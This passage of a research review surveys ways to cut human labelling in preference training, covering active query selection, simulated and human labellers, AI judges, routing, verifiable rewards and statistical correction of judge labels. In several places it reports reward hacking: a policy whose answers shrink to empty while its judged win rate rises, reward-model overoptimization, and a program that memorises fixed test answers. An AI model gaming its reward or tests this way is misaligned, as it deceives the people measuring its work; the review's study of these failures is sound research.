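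Lin and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier selection methods across several models and datasets when a reward model labelled 50 pairs per round. One earlier method, APLP, did worse than random selection on Llama-2. The theorem supporting their method covers very wide, fully connected networks, and they argue, but do not prove, that it also applies to language models.

**Questions for one user.** An assistant can also ask a new user about their preferences, such as how much detail they like. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of questions with a method called CAPE, which first learns how preferences go together across many users. Someone who wants detailed explanations often wants worked examples too, so one answer helps to predict the other. CAPE asks about five of fifteen preferences and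 predicts the rest.

One experiment compared CAPE with a language model that learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning. CAPE needed 2.5 times fewer questions on mathematics problems and seven times fewer on medical ones. On two sets of everyday reasoning problems, the reinforcement-learning model did worse after fifteen questions than CAPE did after one, so the reported saving is "over 15×". But that model was a weak baseline, since assuming that every user has average preferences, without asking any questions, beat it on three of the four sets.

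Most of CAPE's advantage comes from the learned correlations. Five adaptively chosen questions did only as well as six random ones. Learning the correlations also takes many answers. Each subject had 80 training problems with 50 simulated users each, so complete profiles on fifteen preferences would take about 60,000 answers for each subject. A company could reuse the correlations for many later users, but it would first have to collect the answers from real people. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be less consistent than simulated ones.

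### When random choice does as well

Melikidze and colleagues draw the candidate responses for each prompt from 30 language models and use a large language model in place of human annotators. Their two new selection rules favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. One of them, DeltaUCB, picks the pair that could plausibly have the most lopsided result, given the uncertainty in the ensemble's estimates. They report results at least as good as those from fixed selection rules, with as little as a sixth of the labels.

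The apparent conflict with Zhao and Jun, whose method queries near-ties, comes from a difference in goals. Zhao and Jun want to predict the winner of every pair, so they request labels where the winner is in doubt. A model that is learning to write good answers doesn't need to settle near-ties, because either response would do, and it can learn more from the contrast between a good answer and a bad one. But if the difference is obvious, the pair may not need a human label either. Melikidze and colleagues tested a baseline that uses no labels and always prefers the answer of a large model to that of a small one from the same family. They found it effective for DPO but not for training reward models.

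Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection over random choice. They trained models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, using four kinds of simulated labeller, from a small reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Their active method first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. On the harmlessness task, they tried three models with four labellers each, and each selection method had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations. With GPT-5-mini as the labeller, random choice did better for all three models, by 3 to 19 percentage points.

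| Study | Candidates for each prompt | Compared with | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 from the current policy | Offline training | Under a tenth |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 from a fixed model | Random pairs from the same model | About a tenth |
| Ji and colleagues | Two recorded responses | Training on all recorded labels | About half, with pseudo-labels |
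| Melikidze and colleagues | 30, from 30 models | Fixed selection rules | As little as a sixth |
| Oh and colleagues | Several from the current policy | Random pairs from the current policy | No consistent saving |

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, the random-choice baseline was already trained online, and online training accounts for part of the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues report. When random pairs come from the current policy, the labeller also sees what the model is likely to write next, whereas pairs from a fixed model, as in the 2024 experiment, contain few of the excellent responses that the final test depends on.

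The selection rule matters too. A policy can be unpredictable because there are many good ways to phrase an answer, so its unpredictability is weak evidence that the reward is uncertain. Selecting for a large predicted difference then favours pairs whose winner the model already predicts confidently. Neither step measures disagreement within an ensemble. Asghari and colleagues found that selecting pairs with their ensemble did better than selecting them at random under the same online training. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and say that others might do better, so their result is stronger evidence against that method than against active selection in general.

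They also object that active selection made each cycle of labelling and training take 181 seconds instead of 9. That matters when labels are free, but much less when people supply them. At an assumed $3 an hour for the processor, the extra time costs about 14 cents, so saving one $2 label per cycle would more than pay for it. The overhead would be larger for bigger models. The stronger objection is that the method didn't reliably save any labels.

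The one benefit of active selection was that it prevented some failed runs. With the small model Gemma-2B and the reward model Beaver as the labeller, random choice reduced accuracy on standard benchmarks by almost 10 percentage points on average, while active selection left it unchanged. Average accuracy with random choice varied enormously between runs, which suggests that some collapsed and others were fine. With stronger models, the difference between the two methods was much smaller.

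### How few labels are too few

A policy that reaches a good win rate with few labels may still get worse with further training. A reward model trained on fewer labels tends to make more errors, and the policy exploits those errors more as it trains harder. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of a human to label data for smaller ones. As policies were optimised against the smaller models, their scores from those models kept rising, but their scores from the large model rose to a peak and then fell.

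When the policy simply picks the best of several responses, the score from the large model follows the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constant $\alpha$ gives the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ gives the damage from exploiting errors. The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, so halving $\beta$ lets the policy move twice as far before it gets worse, and doubles the height of the peak. Gao and colleagues found that more labels generally led to better peak scores and less exploitation. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

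A developer who uses fewer labels may therefore have to stop training earlier. Online labels should reduce this problem, but earlier online methods still showed tanking. More labels don't always help much either. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues in which standard RLHF improved very little even with substantially more preference data.

Gao and colleagues could detect the exploitation because the large reward model scored the policies independently of the smaller ones. When a policy exploits the simulated labeller itself, no second model scores it independently. In one of the runs by Oh and colleagues, again with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the responses to sixteen test prompts averaged 206 characters at the start, 97 after 100 training steps and 4 after 300. By step 500 all sixteen were empty, yet the model's win rate, as judged by the labeller, had risen above 70%.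 Oh and colleagues noticed such failures because they also ran ordinary benchmarks and read some of the responses. Asghari and colleagues publish a few sensible sample responses, which makes a total collapse unlikely, but their only overall measure of quality is the simulator's win rate, which a milder form of the same problem could have inflated.

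## Experiments in which people answered the queries

Christiano and colleagues ran their 2017 experiments with both human and simulated labellers. In one run of each task, people compared the clips. One of the researchers did this for two of the robot tasks, and contractors did it for the rest. In other runs, a program picked the clip with the higher true reward, which was hidden from the learner. The results therefore show how well a simulated labeller predicts the number of queries people would have to answer.

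### Human and simulated labels in 2017

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons as labels for each of eight simulated robot tasks, and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. The robot policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as labels simulated by a program. In most of the games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often did only as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. A developer who planned from the simulated results could therefore have bought only 50% to 60% of the human labels needed.

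In two tasks people did better than the program. The instructions for Ant, a walking robot, told contractors to prefer an upright robot and to use speed only to break ties, and this hint helped. In the driving game Enduro, the agent rarely overtook another car by chance, so the program had little success to reward, whereas people also rewarded progress towards overtaking. But in Q*bert the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

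The query count leaves out some of the human contribution. The contractors had a written guide to good and bad behaviour in each task, and those judging Atari clips had to play the game for five minutes beforehand. The guide for Ant contained information that 700 comparisons alone might not have conveyed.

The researchers also taught behaviours that had no true reward, answering the queries themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons.

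Christiano and colleagues put the share of the agent's behaviour that people judged at "less than 1%" in the paper and "about 0.1%" in the abstract on the conference's website. The lower figure matches their claimed saving of three orders of magnitude, but people judged about 0.55% of the behaviour in the Atari runs, which fits only the higher figure. Neither figure fits the run in which an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars. That run used 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, so people saw at least 1.6% of the play unless the clips overlapped.

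The researchers compared disagreement-based selection with random choice using only simulated labels, and random choice sometimes did better. The paper therefore doesn't show whether active selection reduces the number of queries people have to answer.

The contractors' timings helped to decide how long the clips should be. Christiano and colleagues found that clips shorter than one or two seconds took about as long to judge as clips of that length, because people needed a while to understand even a very short clip. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. A simulated labeller answers instantly, so experiments with one can't show the tradeoff between information and judging time.

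### Adding demonstrations

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried to get more out of each hour of human time. They estimated that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits an hour, which is consistent with their other figures. At 750 comparisons an hour, perfect answers would provide at most 750 bits. Their contractors made mistakes in 5–10% of comparisons, which reduces the maximum to between 400 and 535 bits.

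A person who plays the game supplies far more data per hour than one who makes comparisons. At 15 moves a second, an hour of play produces 54,000 moves, although many are easy to predict from the previous move. The expert's recorded play lasted 12 to 84 minutes per Atari game, while the most comparisons used in any run, 6,800, would take about nine hours.

Demonstrations also help with exploration. People can only compare what the agent does, and an agent that moves at random in the video game Montezuma's Revenge almost never does anything worth rewarding. Ibarz and colleagues therefore trained the policy to imitate the expert first, then improved it with comparisons. In some runs they also assumed that the expert's clips were better than the early policy's, which turned 500 labelled pairs into 1,500 without further human queries. They chose pairs at random because selecting them by disagreement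 between reward models had brought no improvement and slowed training.

Across nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge and one other game, comparisons alone achieved nothing. In Q*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations beat 6,800 comparisons without them. The exception was Enduro, where the expert played badly and the demonstrations hurt the agent's performance. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

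The halving is an estimate from runs with simulated labels, converted into hours. Contractors labelled only runs that included demonstrations, so there is no comparison of runs with and without demonstrations that uses human labels.

Human labels did better than simulated ones in one game, about as well in most, and clearly worse in three. Random mistakes explain only part of this difference. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors penalised the character's death, which loses no points, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Like the 2017 contractors in Enduro, they were trying to help, but this time their hints were harmful. A simulated labeller that makes random mistakes 10% of the time would not reproduce this problem.

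Later comparisons could correct such errors in the reward model. When Ibarz and colleagues trained a new agent on a fixed reward model from a successful run, the agent learned to exploit it in three games. They found no lasting exploitation when new labels were added throughout training.

### Why the most informative question can be the hardest

An algorithm that chooses its own questions may choose ones that people can't answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. If answers were perfectly reliable, the robot could rule out half the range by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

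They trace the problem to a popular selection rule called volume removal, which favours questions whose answer the robot can't predict. The rule's top choice is a question with two identical options, because the answer is then a pure coin toss. Their alternative, information gain, subtracts the person's own uncertainty:

$$\text{gain}=H(\text{answer})-\text{average of }H(\text{answer, if the person's reward were known})$$

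Here $H$ is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. Suppose every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the user's ideal, and the reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from it. For a choice between 4.9 and 5.1, both terms are close to 1 and the gain is about 0.007 bits. For a choice between 3 and 7, most users have a clear preference, and the gain is about 0.7 bits.

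The same formula gives a stopping rule. The designer sets the minimum number of bits each question must be expected to provide, and the robot stops when no remaining question meets its minimum.

Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from their answers to those questions. But the study did not include random questions, which in simulations produced only slightly more wrong answers than information gain. It also did not measure how many queries information gain saved.

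Hard questions are expensive because less accurate answers need more repeats. By the squared-margin rule from the threshold example, a fall in accuracy from 0.75 to 0.6 multiplies the repeats by

$$\left(\frac{0.25}{0.10}\right)^2=6.25$$

Each step of that example would need 265 repeats instead of 43, raising the total from 430 calls to 2,650. A selection rule that halved the number of questions but lowered accuracy this much would still triple the number of calls.

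Information gain avoids this only if the model of how the person answers is right. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a question is hard only when the two rewards are close. A confusing clip or a long technical answer can be hard to judge even when one option is much better, but the formula would still treat the question as easy.

### How often people agree with themselves

Leike put agreement between OpenAI's labellers at 70–80%. Labellers may disagree because they want different things or because they answer inconsistently. Asking the same person twice isolates the inconsistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. After three days, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs of responses again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time.

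If each answer is independently right with probability $p$, two answers agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so 68% agreement implies that $p$ is 80%. That is close to the 82–89% that Leike's figure implies, so inconsistency alone could explain much of the disagreement between labellers. The tasks were different, though, and 75 comparisons is a small sample. Even if the comparisons were independent, the 95% range would be about 57–79% for agreement and 69–88% for $p$. The number of repeats needed differs about fourfold between the two ends of the range for $p$.

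Participants could say that a response was "slightly better" or "much better". The "slightly better" answers were inconsistent, so the study tested its models only on the "much better" ones. This makes the test data cleaner but removes the hard cases, so a model's accuracy will look higher than it would on all the pairs people were asked about. The researchers had already discarded 151 of the 972 original judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour.

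### Richer answers

A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so a more detailed answer might reduce the number of queries. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers behind the 2017 experiments, suggested this at the time in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, proposing that people give feedback in words or point to the parts of the screen that showed good behaviour. Such answers take longer to give, so fewer queries may not save time.

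In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of question for teaching a program which words are positive. They timed people answering each kind, then ran the learning with simulated annotators based on human data. The last column is their times multiplied by their counts.

| What the person does | Possible answers | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
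|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels one word as positive or negative | 2 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Picks the most (or least) positive of four words and labels it | 8 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Ranks four words and marks where the positive ones end | 120 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs 85% fewer answers than labelling, but it takes a few minutes longer overall than picking one word. Comparing the methods by query complexity alone would favour the slower one.

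Reading takes up much of the time when people judge chatbot answers. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 people who each judged 100 items in each of two datasets. A choice took about 57 seconds on average, excluding long pauses, compared with three to five seconds for the clips used in 2017. Explaining the choice aloud took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes, so an explained judgement has to be as informative as about six plain ones to justify the time.

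Researchers who train on explanations often reuse old ones. The training set of *EnGRICH* (2026) has 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which come with critiques derived from people's comments in an existing dataset. Collecting new critiques for those 12,000 would double the total labelling time if they took as long as the spoken explanations.

Explanations may be worth the extra time if they stay useful for longer. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), two to six people judged each training prompt. They chose the better of two responses, marked whether each one leaked private information or left out something relevant, and described the problem in words. An explanation such as "it reveals the patient's diagnosis" applies to any response that does the same, whereas a preference between two responses doesn't directly apply to a third. In the study, a model uses these annotations to score new responses to the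 same prompt, which could reduce the need for fresh judgements as the policy changes.

Another approach is to help people make better choices. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested an interface that breaks each response into claims. According to *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), a language model extracts the claims, and the display fades the less relevant ones and links corresponding ones. In a study of 160 people, accuracy rose by an average of 5%, but each judgement took 18 seconds longer.

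Whether that is worthwhile depends on how hard the question is. Suppose the gain is five percentage points and an ordinary judgement takes 57 seconds. Going from 75% to 80% accuracy reduces the number of repeats needed by 31%, but each answer takes 32% longer, so total time falls by only about 9%. Going from 60% to 65% reduces total time by about 42%. Shi and colleagues found larger gains when people were less certain, so a developer could reserve the interface for hard comparisons.

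Recording how long people take to answer provides extra information without taking more of their time. A quick answer suggests a clear preference, so response times can indicate how much better the chosen option is, which choices alone fail to show when one option nearly always wins. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports significantly better results than learning from choices alone on image-preference benchmarks. But *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that the standard datasets for language models don't record response times. The signal would probably be weaker when people compare long answers from a model, because differences in reading time could hide differences in certainty.

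In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about ten seconds per judgement. Comparisons were not significantly faster than ratings, partly because they involve twice as much reading, but participants found them more natural and less ambiguous.

### Active selection with people in 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies collect new human answers to questions that an algorithm has selected, and the clearest examples come from robotics. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot first learns from a person's demonstrations. The method then detects which features the demonstrations taught poorly and discards the robot's estimates for them. For example, someone showing the robot how to carry a mug of coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug gets to people. The method next uses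 information gain to select pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features, which a short message tells the person to focus on.

In simulation, discarding the bad estimates improved results by up to 30.8% over standard active learning when there were few queries. The simulated person always followed the message and ignored every other feature. Real people might not, so testing whether the message works required a human study. In that study, the corrected estimates and the messages each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further. The method still depends on a correct diagnosis, since a message about the wrong feature would draw attention away from the right one.

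In *CRED* (2026), each participant answered six selected queries per task. The tasks involved a robot arm at a table and a robot that had to choose a route. Participants found CRED's queries easier and less mentally demanding than those from the comparison methods. Six answers carry at most six bits, which may be enough to adjust a few weights, but training a chatbot takes thousands of comparisons.

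A third robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), had five volunteers answer the queries, with each clip's true score shown above it to help with close calls. In one kind of comparison, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower score, because a movement can score well but look clumsy. A program that answers from the true score would always have chosen the higher-scoring clip.

In experiments with language models, researchers usually avoid collecting new human answers. Lin and colleagues say they used a reward model in ActiveDPO because paying people to label new responses in every round would have made the experiments infeasible. Even in robot control, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used only simulated labels in its main experiments. A side test with existing crowd labels ran into difficulties, which the paper attributes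 to disagreement between annotators. It leaves learning from several people to future work.

Small samples make the human results hard to generalise. A study in which 12 people try both methods has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. With five people, the difference has to be at least about 1.7 standard deviations. The Atari studies had plenty of labels but only one human run per condition. Scores in a game like Breakout vary a lot between runs because they depend on whether the agent happens to discover a particular trick.

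A big developer could afford a larger trial, such as one comparing active with random selection for a chatbot, with five runs of each and 20,000 human labels per run. At 57 seconds per label and $30 an hour, the labeling would take about 3,200 hours and cost about $95,000. No published study appears to have run such a trial.

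## Experiments in which AI judges or automatic checks replaced human calls

In the earlier experiments, simulated labellers stood in for people so that researchers could count queries. Developers also use AI judges to train and test their models, because an AI judgment costs much less than a human one. They replace human calls in four main ways. An AI judge can apply written principles, a router can send people only the hard cases, software can check answers that are clearly right or wrong, and another model's predictions can serve as the reward.

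### AI judges that apply written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot to be harmless without asking anyone which of two responses was more harmful. People wrote about ten principles in ordinary language, and a model applied them in two stages:

1. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answered prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful behaviour. It criticised its own answer according to one of the principles, rewrote it, and repeated the process. The rewritten answers became training examples.
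2. The newly trained chatbot wrote two responses to each of many such prompts. A model chose the response that better fitted a principle, and a reward model learned from these choices. Reinforcement learning then went ahead as usual.

AI judgments replaced every human harmlessness label, but human labels still taught the chatbot to be helpful. Crowdworkers judged the result at least as harmless as a chatbot trained on human harmlessness labels. Part of the advantage probably came from a change of instructions. The people who labelled the earlier data had often rewarded evasive answers, while those who judged the new chatbot were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. New human labels collected under the new instructions might also have improved the chatbot.

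Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained two reward models on the same pairs of responses, one with existing human labels and the other with labels from PaLM 2 L, a large Google model. They ran PaLM 2 L on each pair in both orders and averaged the two results, because language models tend to favour one position. People then evaluated the policies trained with each reward model.

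| Task | Measure | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | Responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. At that ratio, InstructGPT's 50,000 comparisons would cost under $10,000 instead of $100,000. But they chose the judge's instructions by comparing its labels with human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task, so the method still depended on human calls before training began. In their experiments, combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone.

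An AI judge can score every new response during training, so its labels don't go out of date as the policy changes. When Lee and colleagues tried this with a judge no larger than the policy, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. Christiano argued that each new model needs fresh human judgements, and using an AI judge avoids that expense.

These results are several years old and come from tasks that ordinary people can judge. AI feedback has since become routine. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers use AI verdicts to compare models, train reward models and filter machine-written training data. Lambert's textbook describes a newer use, in which an AI judge scores responses against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to questions that have no checkable answer.

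Recent methods still give the judge human material to work from. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI judges follow nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators and see up to eight human-checked examples before they label a new pair. The judge in *PrivacyAlign* uses the same few human annotations to compare every pair of new responses to a prompt, which makes 28 comparisons for eight responses. In another version, a reward model learns from the annotations for all the prompts and then scores responses without access to those annotations.

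### Sending people only the hard cases

A router keeps the AI labels that are probably right and spends human calls on the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the doubtful labels:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of responses.
2. A reward model learns from these labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. If the reward model strongly agrees with a label, the label stays. If it strongly disagrees, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People label a batch of pairs next to the reversed ones, where GPT-4o's labels are least reliable.
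4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the AI labels most likely to be right. The method then goes back to the scoring step.

In step 2, the reward model can check the same labels it learns from because GPT-4o labels the easy pairs fairly consistently. A label that contradicts the pattern in those pairs is probably a mistake.

On Anthropic's dataset of chatbot comparisons, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% when people labelled 6% of the pairs. On a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labelled 7%. Correcting only the pairs that people labelled could have added at most six percentage points on the first dataset. The rest of the gain came from reversed labels and from what the reward model learned about similar pairs. Without human labels, five rounds of the same procedure barely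 improved accuracy.

Xu and colleagues then trained chatbots on the resulting labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with the starting model's. On the Anthropic data, the chatbot trained with routing won 58% of comparisons, and one trained on a full set of human labels won 56%. A chatbot trained only on GPT-4o's labels, which were right three times out of four, won 49% and so showed no improvement over the starting model.

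Xu and colleagues took their "human labels" from existing data corrected by a reward model, without putting any questions to people. They trained the reward model on all the recorded human labels, about 161,000 in the Anthropic data, and reversed the quarter of them that conflicted with its predictions. Every "human call" therefore returned an answer that agreed with this model. Such answers contain no random mistakes and should be easier for another reward model to learn than real ones.

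Xu and colleagues did this because the router treats people's mistakes as hard cases, so uncorrected labels would have sent many wrong answers back into training. They argue that people would make fewer mistakes if they had fewer pairs to label. That is plausible, since the money for 161,000 labels at $2 each would pay for 9,700 labels at about $33 each. But the experiment doesn't test it, and the pairs that confuse GPT-4o may well confuse people too.

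Companies already use routing. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system that labels data for an online retailer according to written rules. It estimates whether a model can answer quickly, should reason first, or would be unreliable either way. Those last cases go to a person, within a fixed budget for human review. The study didn't measure how many human labels the router needs for training, so the labour saved by the whole system is unknown.

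### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, software can check whether an answer is right. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run a program against tests, or verify every step of a formal proof. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model being trained generates several answers to each problem, the software grades them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

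Like Christiano's labelled photographs, checkable problems can be reused for many models. Suppose a developer uses 140,000 problems, as many as MiniMax reported for MiniMax-M1, and samples sixteen answers to each. Marking every answer by hand would take 2.24 million human calls and cost about $4.5 million at $2 each. Software can mark them with no human calls, though someone still has to write the problems, the solutions and the tests. This comparison is a calculation rather than an experimental result, since few developers would pay people to do marking that software can do.

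*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) credits gains in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but points out that the method works only where software can recognise a correct answer. It also cites a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues in which some models trained for mathematics improved even with random rewards. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the checks caused the improvement, unless the experiment includes a comparison with random rewards.

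Automatic checks also test only what their author thought of. If a test runs a sorting program on five fixed lists, a program that has memorised the five answers will pass. Once somebody notices the trick, the developer can fix the test by generating new lists each time. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda, warns that developers who repeatedly fix the exploits they notice will probably leave the ones that are harder to catch. So people have to inspect some of the answers that pass.

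### Rewards without labels

Other methods use neither human labels nor known answers. The simplest is a majority vote, in which the policy answers a question many times and training rewards the most common answer. This helps when the policy is usually right. But if it gives the same wrong answer in 12 of 16 attempts, training makes that mistake more frequent. Voting also requires software to tell whether two answers match, so it doesn't suit essays or advice.

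Consistency training searches for labels that predict one another well and contain few logical contradictions, though even perfectly consistent labels can be wrong. AISI reports that a 2025 method of this kind by Wen and colleagues nearly matched training on supervised labels. It worked on short problems, where related questions are easy to find. For a long task, the model would have to identify which other questions its answer should be consistent with.

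Cross-model entropy, the method that Gorbett and Shirazi proposed in May 2026, gets its reward from a second language model, the verifier. The verifier reads the policy's response and calculates how probable it finds each successive token (a word or part of a word). The reward for a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_{\text{verifier}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

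In the paper's illustration, a thoughtful answer scores −0.6, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 55%. An empty, repetitive answer scores −3.4, or about 3%. The paper's experiments use a version that scores each token separately and compares it with tokens at the same position in other responses.

Several small models, mostly with about a billion parameters or fewer, were trained using a larger Gemma model as the verifier. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared answers to 805 prompts. The trained version of the untuned model Qwen2.5-0.5B won 71% of comparisons with the original but only 34% with the developer's instruction-tuned version. Training with a verifier that had random weights still gave a win rate of about 56% against the original, so only the gain beyond that clearly came from what the verifier had learned.

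Gorbett and Shirazi also say that their method matches DPO, which trains on preference labels. But their model won only 44% of direct comparisons with a DPO-trained model, which is well below 50% and unlikely to be chance with 805 prompts. Against a third model, the two did about equally well, at 36% and 38%. The method seems to achieve much of DPO's improvement without labels, at least for small models.

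It is harder to say how many human labels this saves. The discarded preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, so discarding them saved no human labels. The verifier had also already been trained to follow instructions, and the count excludes any human data its developer used for that training. The deeper limitation is that an unsurprising answer can be wrong. If the verifier has learned a common misconception, it will reward the policy for repeating it.

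| Substitute | Human calls during training | Reported quality | Who judged the quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, written principles | None for harmlessness; helpfulness labels kept | At least as harmless as with human labels | Crowdworkers |
| Lee and colleagues, AI judge | None | About equal to human labels; better on harmlessness | People |
| Xu and colleagues, routing | 6–7% of pairs, with answers from corrected records | Slightly better than the full corrected labels | An AI judge |
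| Automatic checks | None for each answer | Gains in mathematics and programming | Mostly automatic checks |
| Gorbett and Shirazi, cross-model entropy | None | 44% win rate against DPO | Two AI judges |

Only the two oldest experiments in the table asked people to judge the finished models. The routing and cross-model entropy experiments used AI judges for both training and evaluation, so it matters how far a few human labels can correct an AI judge.

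### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers people would approve. An AI judge approves 80% of 100,000 answers. People check 500 other answers, chosen at random, and approve 74%, while the judge approves 81% of the same 500. The judge's approval rate is seven points too high on those 500, so the developer subtracts seven points from 80% and estimates that people would approve 73%.

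This method is called prediction-powered inference. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\bar h_{\text{small}}+\lambda\left(\bar j_{\text{large}}-\bar j_{\text{small}}\right)$$

where $\bar h$ is the average human score, $\bar j$ is the judge's average, and "small" and "large" refer to the two samples. The term in brackets corrects for luck in the small sample. If the judge approves more of the small sample than of the large one, the small sample probably contains unusually good answers, so the formula lowers the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the example. A less reliable judge should get a smaller weight, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's should get zero.

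With unlimited machine labels and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is $1-\rho^2$ times what it would be with the human labels alone. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of human labels, the saving is

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

For $\rho=0.5$, the saving is at most a factor of $1/0.75\approx1.33$, however many machine labels are used, so 750 human labels can at best replace 1,000. For $\rho=0.8$, the limit is $1/0.36\approx2.8$, or 360 human labels in place of 1,000. A tenfold saving requires a correlation of about 0.95. With $\rho=0.8$, ten machine labels for every human one already give a 2.4-fold saving.

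The savings also depend on the weight given to the judge's scores. If those scores vary as much as people's do and correlate with them at 0.5, a weight of 1 does not reduce the number of human labels needed, because the judge's errors cancel out the benefit.

Another approach estimates the judge's error rates. Suppose human checks show that a judge approves 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If it approves 62% of a large sample, the share of good answers must be $(62-20)/(90-20)=60\%$. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into its estimates and allows them to differ between kinds of output. It also reports that most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or use rough fixes, such as rewording the judge's instructions.

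### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't save more than half the human labels. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Each output has one of two true scores, such as right or wrong, and a human label gives the true score.
- The human-labelled outputs are a random sample.
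- The estimate must be unbiased, meaning right on average.
- The judge gives the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 questions, and the judge is wrong about 100 of its answers. The judge is most useful if it catches all 100 failures and wrongly flags 100 good answers. Only half of the 200 answers it flags are then real failures. The squared correlation is 0.44, so the saving is 1.8-fold. As failures become rarer, the saving for this best possible judge approaches twofold.

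A typical judge does worse. If it also has 90% accuracy but catches only 45 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags 45 good answers, the saving is about 1.2-fold. A judge that approves everything would also be right 90% of the time but would save nothing, so high agreement with people is poor evidence that a judge saves labels.

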